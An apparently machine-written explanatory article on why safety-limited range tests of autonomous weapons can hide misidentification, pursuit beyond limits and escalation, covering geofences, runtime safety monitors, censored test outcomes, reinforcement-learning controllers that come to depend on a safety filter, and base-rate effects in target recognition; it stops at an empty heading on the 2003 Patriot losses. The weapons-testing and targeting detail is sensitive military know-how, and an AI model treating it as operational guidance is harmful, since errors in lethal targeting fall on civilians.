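# What live tests under safety limits cannot show about autonomous weapons

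## How autonomous weapons are tested, and how a safe test can hide behaviour

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces test such weapons before using them, mostly on military ranges. To keep people safe, range staff clear the ground, set electronic boundaries around the flight, take out the explosive and keep a stop command ready. These precautions also make the test less like combat, where a weapon might attack the wrong thing, chase a target too far or draw an enemy into a bigger fight. On a well-run range, testers have few chances to see any of this behaviour. Anyone deciding whether such a weapon is fit for use therefore needs to know how much the tests missed and whether other evidence can make up for it.

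### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs these weapons. States have not agreed on an international definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The US definition suits a discussion of testing because it depends on who picks the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

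The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, is one of the simplest examples. It is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its crew sends it to a place where they expect enemy radars, and it detects a radar's transmissions and dives on it without anyone approving that particular target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The article also describes the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which can reportedly use AI to find, choose and attack targets with no control link.

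A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group but "any tank of this model" is not, so a weapon sent to attack any tank of a given model selects its own targets.

The same weapon can be used with or without human approval of each attack. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, according to Just Security, but its operators reportedly make the final decision on each attack. If an operator must approve every strike in a trial, testers can see which targets the software proposes, but not what happens when a bad proposal is carried out.

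### Three kinds of dangerous behaviour

Misidentification occurs when a weapon wrongly classifies a person or object as the kind of target it may attack. For example, a Harpy-like drone might mistake a civilian weather radar for an air-defence radar. If the drone then strikes, it causes an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The US definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so a weapon can cause an unintended engagement even when it identifies its target correctly.

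Pursuit beyond intended limits means that a weapon goes on searching or attacking outside the area, or after the time, its commander intended. One example, from Just Security, is a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt for them one by one, they might go further than the commander meant, even if they stay inside the assigned box throughout.

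Escalation is the hardest of these to define, and the directive's glossary has no entry for it. Here it means that a weapon's action prompts a response from the other side, human or machine, and the exchange grows beyond what the commanders intended. A weapon might hit the right target, within its limits, and still set off a larger clash. Because escalation depends on how both sides act, it is difficult to find by examining one weapon alone.

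### From the laboratory to the fielding decision

Developers start testing an autonomous weapon long before it flies. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes an autonomous system's work as a loop in which the system observes through its sensors, orients itself by working out what the signals mean, decides, and acts. Orienting and deciding happen entirely in software, so developers can test them repeatedly in a wide range of simulated surroundings. Observing and acting involve the physical world. What a sensor can pick out depends on background noise, clutter and the path the signal took to reach it, so the weapon eventually has to be tested outdoors.

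The manufacturer runs its own tests first. Government engineers then run developmental tests to measure the weapon against its technical requirements and look for faults while there is still time to fix them. Operational tests follow, with typical users in conditions meant to resemble combat. According to the National Academies' *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021), their purpose is to find out both whether a weapon meets its stated requirements and whether it performs against a determined and well-armed adversary. A commander who does not know this may endanger soldiers by trusting the weapon too much.

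Test results inform the decision to field a weapon, which means putting it into operational use. For most autonomous weapons in the United States, three senior defence officials must approve the start of formal development, and three must approve fielding after checking, among other things, that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions. Testing continues after fielding because the software changes. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, a continuum of overlapping stages should replace the old sequence of separate ones, and updates may arrive weekly or even daily. Each test result therefore applies to one version of the weapon, and testers have to show that it still holds for the next.

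These rules are under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) raised the concern that a rapid revision could speed up fielding and shorten testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons it has put through the review. Outsiders can therefore seldom check how testers handled a given weapon, and much of the public argument has to rely on published procedures.

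### What a range does to stay safe

Autonomy makes a test range's job harder. An operator with years of training is normally one of the safeguards in a test, but an autonomous weapon is not under that person's continuous control. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, tests of autonomous systems may also often have to begin before anyone fully understands the hazards.

The first precaution is distance from people. US ranges agree on common rules through the Range Commanders Council, which published the advisory standard *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* in 2018. Under this standard, the preferred option is to keep flights over unpopulated ground. Range staff watch the ground or fence it off to make sure it is empty, and they can reserve the airspace for aircraft taking part in the test. If they cannot contain the hazard, one alternative is to show that the expected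 number of casualties is below one per million flight hours.

A geofence is a boundary on a map, and a vehicle that crosses it is made to turn, taken over or destroyed. The Range Commanders Council's *User Guide for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operations on the National Ranges* (2019) lists geofences among its containment measures, along with back-up radio links and software that flies a drone home if it loses contact.

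A safety monitor is software or hardware that watches the autonomous system and takes over when the system is about to break a set limit, such as a minimum height or a minimum distance from another aircraft. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance.

The flight termination system is a cruder safeguard: onboard equipment that can end the flight in a controlled way, for example by destroying the vehicle on command. A range may require it to be independent of the weapon's own controls, so that a fault in the weapon cannot disable it.

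Testers also use inert rounds, which carry no explosive charge and often have measuring equipment in its place. This lets testers learn where a round strikes without causing an explosion.

Safety officers watch the whole event and have the authority to stop it if someone ignores a control measure or the vehicle exceeds a limit. (The Range Commanders Council calls these people "safety monitors", which invites confusion with the software.)

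Planners take some of the most consequential precautions before the day of the test. A new vehicle with few flight hours may behave in ways nobody has foreseen. Under the council's criteria, planners can manage that uncertainty by preparing for contingencies, having the responsible official accept the risk, or changing or dropping the test. If a hazard cannot be fully contained and there is no compelling need for the data, the criteria require planners to avoid the test, which then adds neither a failure nor a success to the record.

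### Four ways to hide behaviour

Suppose a loitering munition hunts for truck-mounted radars. The incidents below are invented, but each follows from an ordinary precaution.

A safety precaution can hide an error by removing what would trigger it. Suppose a munition's software would mistake a television van with a dish on its roof for a radar truck. Such a van might be present in combat, but range staff clear the valley before a test flight, so the munition attacks the right vehicle every time.

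On another flight, the munition follows the target truck towards the edge of the range. At the geofence, the safety monitor takes over and turns the munition around, so testers cannot tell from the log whether it would have stopped following the truck 200 metres further on or continued into the next town. Statisticians call such a result a censored observation because the trial stopped before its outcome was known.

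A precaution can also alter the weapon. Suppose the test version carries a radio transmitter and recorders instead of a warhead, and is two kilograms lighter as a result. It turns more tightly than the combat version and keeps the truck in its camera's view through a sharp bend. The combat version would lose sight of the truck there, search again and perhaps lock on to something else.

Finally, the inert round strikes the truck without exploding. There is no smoke to obscure the view of a second munition's camera, no neighbouring radar crew switches off its set in alarm, and nobody fires back. Because the round is inert, the test cannot show what the weapon, other munitions and the enemy would have done after a real explosion.

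A single safety measure can hide behaviour in several of these ways. Installing a flight termination system alters the weapon, and using it interrupts the weapon's behaviour. Clearing people from the range removes both bystanders whom the weapon might mistake for targets and anyone who might react to an attack. Distinguishing the mechanisms is still useful because their remedies differ. Testers can restore some missing stimuli by parking a van with a dish in the valley, and they can learn more about a chase by moving the fence outwards, but neither step provides an enemy who shoots back.

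### The claim, and the case against it

Field conditions are the full mix of places, people, objects, weather and enemy actions that a weapon meets in use. A safety measure can remove or cut short the conditions that would bring out a dangerous behaviour, or change the weapon in a way that affects that behaviour. The central claim is that when this happens, a test record free of the behaviour is weak evidence that the weapon will not show it in the field. If one munition would attack the television van and another would not, both produce the same record in a valley with no van, so a buyer cannot tell from the record which one is on offer.

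This claim is only about what the tests can show. A given weapon may have no hidden fault, and range tests can still be useful for the many things they do measure, such as accuracy against the intended target.

A stronger claim is that safe tests miss the most dangerous behaviour in particular. There is reason to suspect this, because safety staff decide what to prevent according to how much harm it could do, so the gaps in the test record should cluster around the worst outcomes. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), which covers guided rockets, artillery and missile intercepts, sets complete containment of hazards as a goal for ranges, for malfunctioning flights as well as normal ones. But there are exceptions. Attacking a full bus would be among the worst things an autonomous weapon could do, yet testers can check for part of that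 error quite safely with an empty bus and an inert round. The stronger claim therefore has to be justified separately for each behaviour.

Tests also fall short of combat for reasons other than safety. The National Academies found that US ranges were not designed to test a whole chain of connected systems, from first detection to strike. They also found that ranges are losing access to land, airspace and radio frequencies, and that as a result the Pentagon will have to field weapons it has not tested against certain threats. The Department of Defense guidebook adds that realistic data on how adversaries would behave in a future war do not exist, and that those adversaries work to mislead anyone who tries to collect such data.

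Defenders of range safety can argue that the precautions reveal more than they hide. National ranges exist, in the words of the Range Commanders Council user guide, "to allow potentially hazardous tests and training to take place" without endangering the public. A range commander is very unlikely to let an immature weapon choose its own targets with no means of stopping it. With a termination system on board and empty ground below, the commander can allow the flight and let testers jam the weapon, feed it decoys and push it towards failure. Testers also learn from a takeover at the boundary, because it shows that the weapon was heading out of the permitted area. Commanders may accept risks above the normal criteria, with a documented waiver, when the mission warrants it.

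All of this is true, and it is compatible with the central claim. The defenders argue that a safe test is better than no test, which it plainly is, while the central claim is about how a safe test differs from the field. The two would conflict if there were evidence that the precautions are relaxed as a weapon matures, until the last tests come close to field conditions. The user guide does say that controls can "presumably be reduced over time" as a programme improves its safety. That is plausible for geofences and termination systems, which guard against bad flying. A drone that has spent a thousand hours inside its airspace can reasonably be given more room, but no number of good flights would justify putting unprotected civilians in the target area.

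## How safety equipment changes the weapon under test

Some of a range's safety equipment travels inside the weapon. A US missile on a test flight often carries a unit, absent from the combat version, that radios measurements to the ground and can end the flight on command. Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2025), in *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems*, note that a failure anywhere in the chain linking this unit to the ground either prevents the launch or will probably end the flight. Older units also need a line of sight to the ground, and the radio horizon is typically only 40 to 60 kilometres away, so testers need relay aircraft or another workaround to fly a long-range weapon its full distance. Newer units carry the termination logic on board and compare the weapon's position with boundaries that planners load before launch. NASA and the US Space Force already use them for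 space launches. These units remove the distance limit, but they are still equipment that the combat version lacks.

The differences safety equipment introduces are often harmless, but occasionally one hides an important fault. Spacecraft engineers have a method for telling which differences are harmless.

### Test as you fly

"Test as you fly" is the principle that engineers should test a system in the configuration and conditions in which they will use it. It became established in spaceflight, where engineers can't bring a vehicle back for repairs. NASA's *Test as You Fly, Fly as You Test, and Demonstrate Margin* (2002) calls for ground tests and simulations that accurately reflect the planned mission, with some margin added. It finds that the Mars Polar Lander project, whose lander was lost on arrival at Mars in 1999, fell short of this.

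The formal version of the method grew out of repeated failures of this kind. *Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems* (White and Tilney, 2016) reports that several missions met every requirement on the ground and then failed early in flight. Engineers had checked each requirement separately but had never run the missions as operators would, with the real timing, sequence and workload.

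In one of their cases, a protective device hid a fatal fault. NASA launched the WIRE satellite in March 1999 with an infrared telescope that needed frozen hydrogen to keep it cold. Soon after it reached orbit, controllers switched on the electronics that fire its explosive charges. As it started up, a chip in that unit put out stray signals for a few thousandths of a second, which fired the charges and blew off the telescope's cover. The hydrogen escaped, the satellite tumbled, and the mission ended.

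Engineers had switched the same unit on many times on the ground. But the simulator for the explosive charges was very sensitive, so they had fitted it with a 23-millisecond delay to protect the relay contacts. The stray signal ended within 14 milliseconds, before the simulator could record it. The ground tests also differed from flight in two other ways. The power supply in an earlier test raised its voltage too slowly to trigger the fault, and the chip malfunctioned only after several hours without power, but it was never off that long between tests.

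White and Tilney accept that a test usually cannot copy the mission exactly. They ask engineers to list each exception, meaning each way a test departs from the mission, and to work out what kind of flaw it could hide and how bad the result could be. The engineers must also consider flaws that appear only when two conditions coincide. If an exception could hide a mission-ending flaw, they must find another way to show that the flaw is absent. Many exceptions have no credible link to a critical failure and can come off the list.

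For the loitering munition in the previous section, one entry would record that the test version is two kilograms too light, which could hide a tendency to lose the target in a sharp bend. Testers would clear the entry by adding two kilograms of ballast in the right place and flying the bend again.

Some possible faults have no easy check, so engineers rule them out by analysis. According to The Aerospace Corporation's *Design Assurance*, a critical fault ruled out only by analysis should stay listed as a risk to the whole programme, because analysis covers only the factors known at the time and leaves out unknown interactions. This matters especially for autonomous weapons, because the main uncertainty is how they interact with their surroundings.

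How well the method works also depends on when people apply it. Gill, Gurecki and colleagues write in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach* that NASA has no agency-wide standard for it. Programmes often record and accept the remaining risks near the end, when there is little time or money left to reduce them. For Artemis, NASA's programme of crewed flights to the Moon, they propose scoring every gap between test and flight during test planning and recording them all in one searchable database.

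### The Mark 14 torpedo

The best-known weapons case is the Mark 14, the US Navy's main submarine torpedo when the country entered the Second World War. Peacetime testing had missed three faults in it. Each torpedo cost around $10,000, so the Navy wanted to recover them after practice shots. Crews fired them with water-filled exercise heads, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated to the surface. Live shots were extremely rare. In 1926 the Navy fired two shots at an old submarine to test a prototype of the magnetic exploder, which was supposed to go off beneath a ship's keel, and only one exploded. The Navy held no full live trial of the finished torpedo and exploder before the war.

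From December 1941 submarine captains reported that well-aimed torpedoes had failed. The Bureau of Ordnance, which had developed the weapon, tended to blame the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired through a fishing net off Western Australia, using exercise heads weighted to match a real warhead. The holes in the net showed that the torpedoes ran about 11 feet too deep. Earlier tests had not revealed the error, partly because the usual exercise heads were lighter than a warhead and partly because the depth recorder had a similar error.

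Once crews corrected the depth, more torpedoes exploded too early, and in June 1943 Admiral Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder. The torpedoes then relied on a simpler mechanism that fires on contact, which also failed. In July, eleven torpedoes from the submarine *Tinosa* hit a stationary Japanese tanker without exploding. Lockwood's staff fired live torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped dummy warheads from a crane onto steel plate. They found that a square hit, which every captain tried for, often jammed the firing pin. A working fix reached the fleet that autumn, almost two years into the war.

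White and Tilney give a general warning that fixing one problem can reveal another that nobody could have seen before. That fits this history well, because no one could learn much about the firing pin while the torpedoes were passing under their targets.

The Mark 14 did not choose its own targets, and cost limited its testing more than safety did. Its net trials are also somewhat reassuring for range officers, because they used no explosive and still revealed the depth fault once the exercise head weighed as much as the real one. An inert round can be a good test of everything except the explosion, provided that somebody has checked what else changed when the explosive was removed.

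### How a safety monitor takes over

Ballast can make up for a missing warhead, but a safety monitor is harder to compensate for because it changes what the weapon does during a test. The best-documented example is TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments), which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built for the Pentagon's test organisations. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes its design and first flights, and *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) covers later trials.

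Before a flight, the test director lists the limits the aircraft must respect and chooses a response to each breach, such as flying to a safe point and circling there. The director or the range safety officer can add or change limits during the flight. On board, the autonomy software chooses the points to fly to next and sends them towards the autopilot. A program called the Watchdog sits between the two. It reads the aircraft's measurements, including position and bank angle, and receives the positions of other vehicles by radio from a ground station.

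The Watchdog checks for four kinds of violation:

- the aircraft crosses a boundary, either the outer fence or the edge of a no-go zone inside it;
- it comes too close to another real vehicle;
- it exceeds one of its own limits, such as a maximum bank angle;
- it loses its radio link.

When the Watchdog detects one, it cuts out the autonomy software and sends its own commands straight to the autopilot. The test director can then resume the run, repeat it with changes or go on to the next one. A human pilot can also take over through the aircraft's ordinary control link. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, engineers put the autonomy software and the Watchdog on separate processors so that a crash in the autonomy software could not disable the Watchdog.

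TACE also simulates vehicles and forces for the aircraft to react to. A computer on the ground runs the simulation and sends the aircraft those it might be able to detect. Software on board then models what the aircraft's sensors would pick up and passes the result to the autonomy as if it were a real detection. The simulated forces can respond to what the aircraft does. But the aircraft's real camera never captures them, so such a run tests the autonomy's decisions without testing recognition. This limit matters when virtual objects have to stand in for real ones.

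The first flights took place at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland, with a small fixed-wing drone. The team designed each scenario to make the autonomy software break a rule, and the Watchdog intervened as intended. For example, it kept the drone away from other vehicles while the drone was interacting with a simulated one. These flights are good evidence that the Watchdog works. We can learn little from them about how often an autonomous aircraft would break the rules in scenarios not designed to cause it, and neither paper reports a rate.

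In one of the ten scenarios flown at Edwards, two small aircraft searched together for a simulated ground vehicle that was driving round a loop. One found it and sent its position to the other, which flew over to join in but came closer to the first than the rules allowed. The Watchdog then took over and made both aircraft abandon the target and fly to separate waiting points.

The takeover was the right outcome for range safety. But a second later the two aircraft might have moapart on their own, collided, or kept tracking uncomfortably close to each other, and nobody can tell from the flight which would have happened. If they had been armed, the takeover would have come just as they converged on a target, the part of the mission a tester most wants to see.

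### What six takeovers leave open

The Edwards run is a censored observation, like the truck chase in the previous section that ended at the geofence. One such run is a minor problem, but over a whole test campaign they restrict what anyone can conclude about how often the weapon breaks its limits.

Suppose a team flies an autonomous weapon on 200 sorties. It stays within its limits throughout 194 of them, and the monitor takes over on the other 6. The team wants to know how often the weapon would have violated its limits with no monitor on board. It might have corrected itself all six times, giving 0 violations in 200 sorties, or exceeded its limits every time, giving 6 in 200, or 3 percent. The rate for these sorties could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 3 percent, and the count of takeovers is not evidence for one end of that range over the other.

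Sampling error also adds uncertainty, because another 200 sorties would turn out a little differently. If all six were real violations, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the violation rate extends up to about 6.4 percent.

More flying reduces only the sampling error. After 2,000 sorties with 60 takeovers, the observed rate would still lie between 0 and 3 percent. A more cautious monitor widens the range, even though the weapon is the same. If the safety officer moves the fence inwards and the monitor takes over on 20 of the 200 sorties, the range becomes 0 to 10 percent.

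Leaving out the six sorties that the monitor ended would give a record of 194 clean flights out of 194, but the missing outcomes are likely to be worse than the recorded ones, because the monitor ends a sortie when the weapon is heading for trouble. Medical researchers have more careful methods for handling patients who drop out of a trial, but the standard ones assume that people leave for reasons unconnected with their illness, such as moving to another city. Counting every takeover as a violation is safer, but it may overstate how often the weapon would have committed one, and it gives a developer a reason to ask for a less sensitive monitor.

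A takeover also prevents testers from seeing what the weapon would have done later in the flight. If the monitor takes over ten minutes into a planned hour, the testers lose fifty minutes in which the weapon might have picked a wrong target or run low on battery at a bad moment. An example from spaceflight shows the risk of testing in fragments. Gill and colleagues recount that before the first orbital test flight of its Starliner capsule in 2019, Boeing tested the software in sections and never ran the roughly 48 hours from launch to docking in one go. The capsule failed to dock with the space station on that flight.

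### When software learns with a monitor present

A monitor can change the software as well as the flight, if the software was trained while a monitor was running. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. If it tries something reckless and the monitor substitutes a safe action without signalling the change to the program, the program still receives the reward for the good result and learns nothing about what its own action would have done.

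Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured how much this matters. They trained 880 controllers in simulation to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They varied the type of monitor, the learning algorithm and whether the controller lost points each time the monitor intervened, and repeated each combination with ten random starting points. Then they ran every trained controller 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off. If performance dropped sharply with the monitor off, the controller had come to depend on it.

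The table gives their success rates for one learning algorithm and one type of monitor, which switches to a simple backup controller at the last safe moment.

| Task | Penalty for takeovers in training | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
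| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

A tester who saw only the 92 percent in the third row would badly overrate that controller. But the effect is inconsistent. The pendulum controllers showed no dependence on the monitor, and neither did the three-dimensional docking controllers trained with a penalty for takeovers. Even within one row, some controllers became dependent and others did not because of their different random starting points. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always carries a risk of dependence, and that penalizing takeovers reduces it.

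Success rates can also hide bad behaviour. Another monitor, which used a boundary worked out in advance, was tested on two-dimensional docking. Controllers trained with it but not penalised for its takeovers succeeded 85 percent of the time with it on and 83 percent with it off. With it off, however, they broke the speed limits on about 155 of the roughly 230 steps in an average run, so the similar success rates did not show that they could behave safely without it. The main cause was the reward, which gave them no reason to keep to the limits, rather than the monitor. Controllers trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty also broke the limits about half the time, while those penalised for takeovers broke them on roughly one step in 600.

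Later researchers have mostly stopped trying to make the controller safe on its own. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) repeats the warning that a controller may come to depend on its safety filter (another name for this kind of monitor), but adds that this is no problem if the filter stays on during deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not lower the performance a controller can eventually reach. The proof covers the controller and filter together, so it gives no assurance about the controller alone.

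Two papers from the autumn of 2026 treat the controller and its safety filter as one system. *Turning Safety into Competence* trains robots to compete against each other. Its controller learns to "cooperate with the filter", and the method depends on keeping the same filter in training and in use. *FAITH* also trains its controller with the filter in place, so that the controller can adapt to being overruled, and evaluates the two together.

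*Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers to balance a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart and fly a quadrotor drone while updating their commands as seldom as possible. With the monitor and its penalty disabled, the average time between updates fell on all three tasks, from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds for the quadrotor. A measure of how far the quadrotor strayed from its target state tripled. The experiment disabled the monitor and penalty together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

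The measurements of dependence come from small control problems, and none of this work involves a weapon. The problem also arises only in software that learned with a monitor running. A developer who trains without a monitor and adds one for the test flights avoids it, at least until someone uses data from those flights for training. If software did learn with a monitor, and the monitor is removed before the weapon goes to war, the army fields the software without the monitor it was tested with. Leaving the monitor on keeps the two together, but at least the limits would have to change, because a boundary drawn around a Californian test range means nothing over a battlefield.

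### Bolder tests and better records

The Department of Defense guidebook takes a more favourable view of monitors. It says they permit "more aggressive exploratory testing", and defenders of range safety say much the same of termination systems. Monitors have the further advantage that testers can recover the vehicle after a problem and fly it again. The guidebook expects monitors to widen test coverage in this way, especially for rare and awkward situations. It also lists drawbacks. The boundary of safe behaviour is hard to define when many quantities matter at once, the monitor uses computing power that the weapon may need, and the monitor itself must be tested.

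This is a good argument for having monitors. A team that would fly 20 easy sorties without one may fly 200 demanding ones with it, and will surely learn more. But each sortie shows the weapon's own behavior only until takeover, and demanding sorties produce more takeovers. A demanding campaign may find many more faults than an easy one and still leave a wider range of possible violation rates. Whether that happens depends largely on what the team records.

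The most direct remedy is to keep the autonomy software running after the takeover and log the commands it would have issued. Suppose the log shows that in four of the six takeovers, the software had already ordered a turn away from the boundary, early enough for the aircraft to stay inside. The testers can then count those four as harmless, and the range shrinks from 0–3 percent to 0–1 percent. They need a reliable model of how the aircraft turns, but turning is among the easier things to measure on a test range.

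The log of the autonomy's commands quickly loses its value after the Watchdog takes over. Commands from the first second or two show what the autonomy was about to do. A minute later, the Watchdog has turned the aircraft round, and the commands show only how the autonomy reacts to a view it would never have had if left alone.

A fuller log also records why the software acted as it did. Scheidt and colleagues distinguish "black box" records of what the autonomy did from "white box" records of why it did it, and in 2015 only the black box records were working. The guidebook now recommends white box recording, which it calls cognitive instrumentation. Engineers build in tools that record the sensor readings, the software's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. After a near miss, such a record could show whether the software had failed to detect the other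 aircraft or had detected it and carried on, two faults that need different repairs. The guidebook cautions that these tools are expensive, produce a great deal of data and may still not explain what an AI-based component was doing.

Another remedy is to run the monitor in a record-only mode, where it records when it would have taken over but lets the weapon keep flying. Each record then comes with a real outcome, so the observation is no longer censored. Hamilton and colleagues did much the same in simulation when they switched the monitor off and counted the violations. Lutz and colleagues describe a partial precedent on a real range. The Navy's Atlantic Test Range wanted the boundary checks from TACE as an aid for the drone's operator on the ground, with no extra processor on the aircraft. Such a warning leaves the aircraft unchanged, but an operator who acts on it cuts the run short just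 as the Watchdog would.

Record-only running is acceptable where crossing a limit hurts nobody. A team could draw a practice boundary a kilometre inside the real one, let the weapon cross it, and keep the takeover and the termination system for the real boundary. It could test the minimum distance from other aircraft using a simulated one, where a collision would hurt nobody. No safety officer would agree to record-only running at the real boundary or with a crewed aircraft, so the takeovers will continue there and testers will have to work from the logs.

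## Misidentification when the range is empty

A log records how a weapon's software handled the objects in front of it, but nothing about a school bus that range staff turned away that morning. A test for misidentification is therefore limited by which non-targets are on the range.

### From sensor data to a target decision

A camera or radar gives the weapon's computer only numbers, such as the brightness of each point in an image or the strength of each echo. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition with imaging radar, divides the processing of this data into two stages. Detection searches a wide scene for places that might hold a target. Classification then assigns each place to a category, such as "oil tanker".

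The classifier typically scores an object against each category it was trained to recognize. If the score for a permitted target passes a threshold set by the developers, the software identifies the object as a target. It may also wait until several observations agree, or check that the object is inside the assigned area. A lower threshold detects more real targets but also misidentifies more other objects as targets. As long as some harmless vehicles score as high as some real targets, any threshold will either miss some real targets or misidentify some harmless vehicles.

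The classifier learned its categories from a limited set of examples, and it tends to score an unfamiliar object by how closely it resembles them. A farm vehicle with a long boom might be classified as a gun. Friendly troops may drive the same model of tank as the enemy, so even perfect recognition of the model would not show whose tank it is. A burnt-out wreck keeps much of its outline and can draw a second munition while medics are working beside it. The enemy also builds decoys to score highly as targets.

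Damage and disguise lower the score that a munition's recognition software gives a real target. A munition that passes over a tank covered in branches keeps searching, and may then attack a lorry as the next best candidate. A test cannot reveal this error if the range holds only intact tanks on bare ground.

### One wrong declaration in ten

Suppose an area holds 500 vehicles, of which 5 are targets. The weapon detects 90 percent of targets and mistakes 1 in 1,000 of the other vehicles for targets. On average, it correctly identifies 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 targets and misidentifies 495 × 0.001 ≈ 0.5 other vehicles as targets. About one in ten of its target identifications is therefore wrong.

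The table puts the same weapon in four places.

| Place | Targets | Other vehicles | Correct declarations | Wrong declarations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared range | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Range with some civilian vehicles | 5 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| The area above | 5 | 495 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Busy city | 5 | 4,995 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 53% |

The rarer targets are among the objects a weapon examines, the larger the share of its target declarations that are wrong, even if its error rates stay the same. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. On a range cleared of everything but targets, every declaration must be correct, even for a weapon that would misidentify half of all civilian vehicles as targets.

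The averages also don't show how errors cluster. If the risk were independent for each of the 495 vehicles, the weapon would wrongly declare at least one a target in about 39 percent of missions. Real errors are seldom spread so evenly. For example, the software might always mistake one model of delivery van for a missile launcher, and one vehicle in 1,000 might be that model. The weapon would make no such errors in most districts, which have none of these vans, but it would declare twenty targets in one car park in the district with the van company's depot.

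Testers can measure the false-acceptance rate without putting 495 bystanders on the range. They can use recordings of ordinary traffic, for instance, and then calculate the result for any mix of vehicles. Pinning down a rate as low as 1 in 1,000 would take many thousands of recordings, but recordings are cheap and put nobody at risk. The calculation assumes that a rate measured in one place holds in the next.

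### How well recognition travels

The Department of Defense guidebook warns that AI components can have "unknown performance in untested scenarios". In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how much performance can change in such scenarios. The experiments use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image of the ground.

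On MSTAR, the standard public test set, modern networks correctly identify which of ten military vehicles an image shows about 99 percent of the time. Shaya removed the vehicle from each image by blanking out the middle, then trained and tested a network on the thin frame of ground that was left. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle is similar in the training and test images, so a network can score well by learning to recognize the ground.

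Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained the network on images from sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on images from a factory, a town and woodland. Random guessing would be correct 2.5 percent of the time.

| What the network received | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
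| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In the new scenes, accuracy rose by 8 points when Shaya removed the background. Most of the accuracy loss remained, so the background explains only a small part of it.

Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training. With the amount of training data held fixed, accuracy averaged 57 percent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83 and 89 percent at that angle.

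Shaya also found that when most vehicle types had training images from the angle under test and a few did not, the network recognised those few less often than when no type had such images. At a gap of 45 degrees, it recognised 9.0 percent of them instead of 22.4 percent, and it misidentified most of the rest as types that had training images from that angle. If a developer collected thorough images of enemy tanks but patchy ones of civilian lorries, a network might similarly mistake lorries for tanks, though Shaya did not test that case.

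These numbers don't measure how often a fielded weapon would fail. The network had to classify each vehicle as one of 40 civilian types, which is harder than deciding whether something is a tank, and a weapon can be designed not to attack when its scores are low. A serious developer would also train on more than two simple scenes. Still, a high score on familiar scenes is a poor guide to the score elsewhere. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. On ordinary MSTAR images it scored 99.1 percent, the same as the other network. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored about 6 points higher than the other network, so it had picked up more from the ground, which the ordinary test could not have shown.

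Camera-based detectors have a similar problem. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors, all trained on civilian images, on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames include snow, rain and vehicles partly hidden by trees. The recordings are private, so none of the detectors could have been trained on them. The best detector reached an average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, of nearly 30 percent. Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground.

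Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their test is lenient in one respect, because they merged civilian and military vehicles into a single class. A detector would get full marks for finding both a family car and a T-72 tank, so the scores don't show how well it would tell them apart.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

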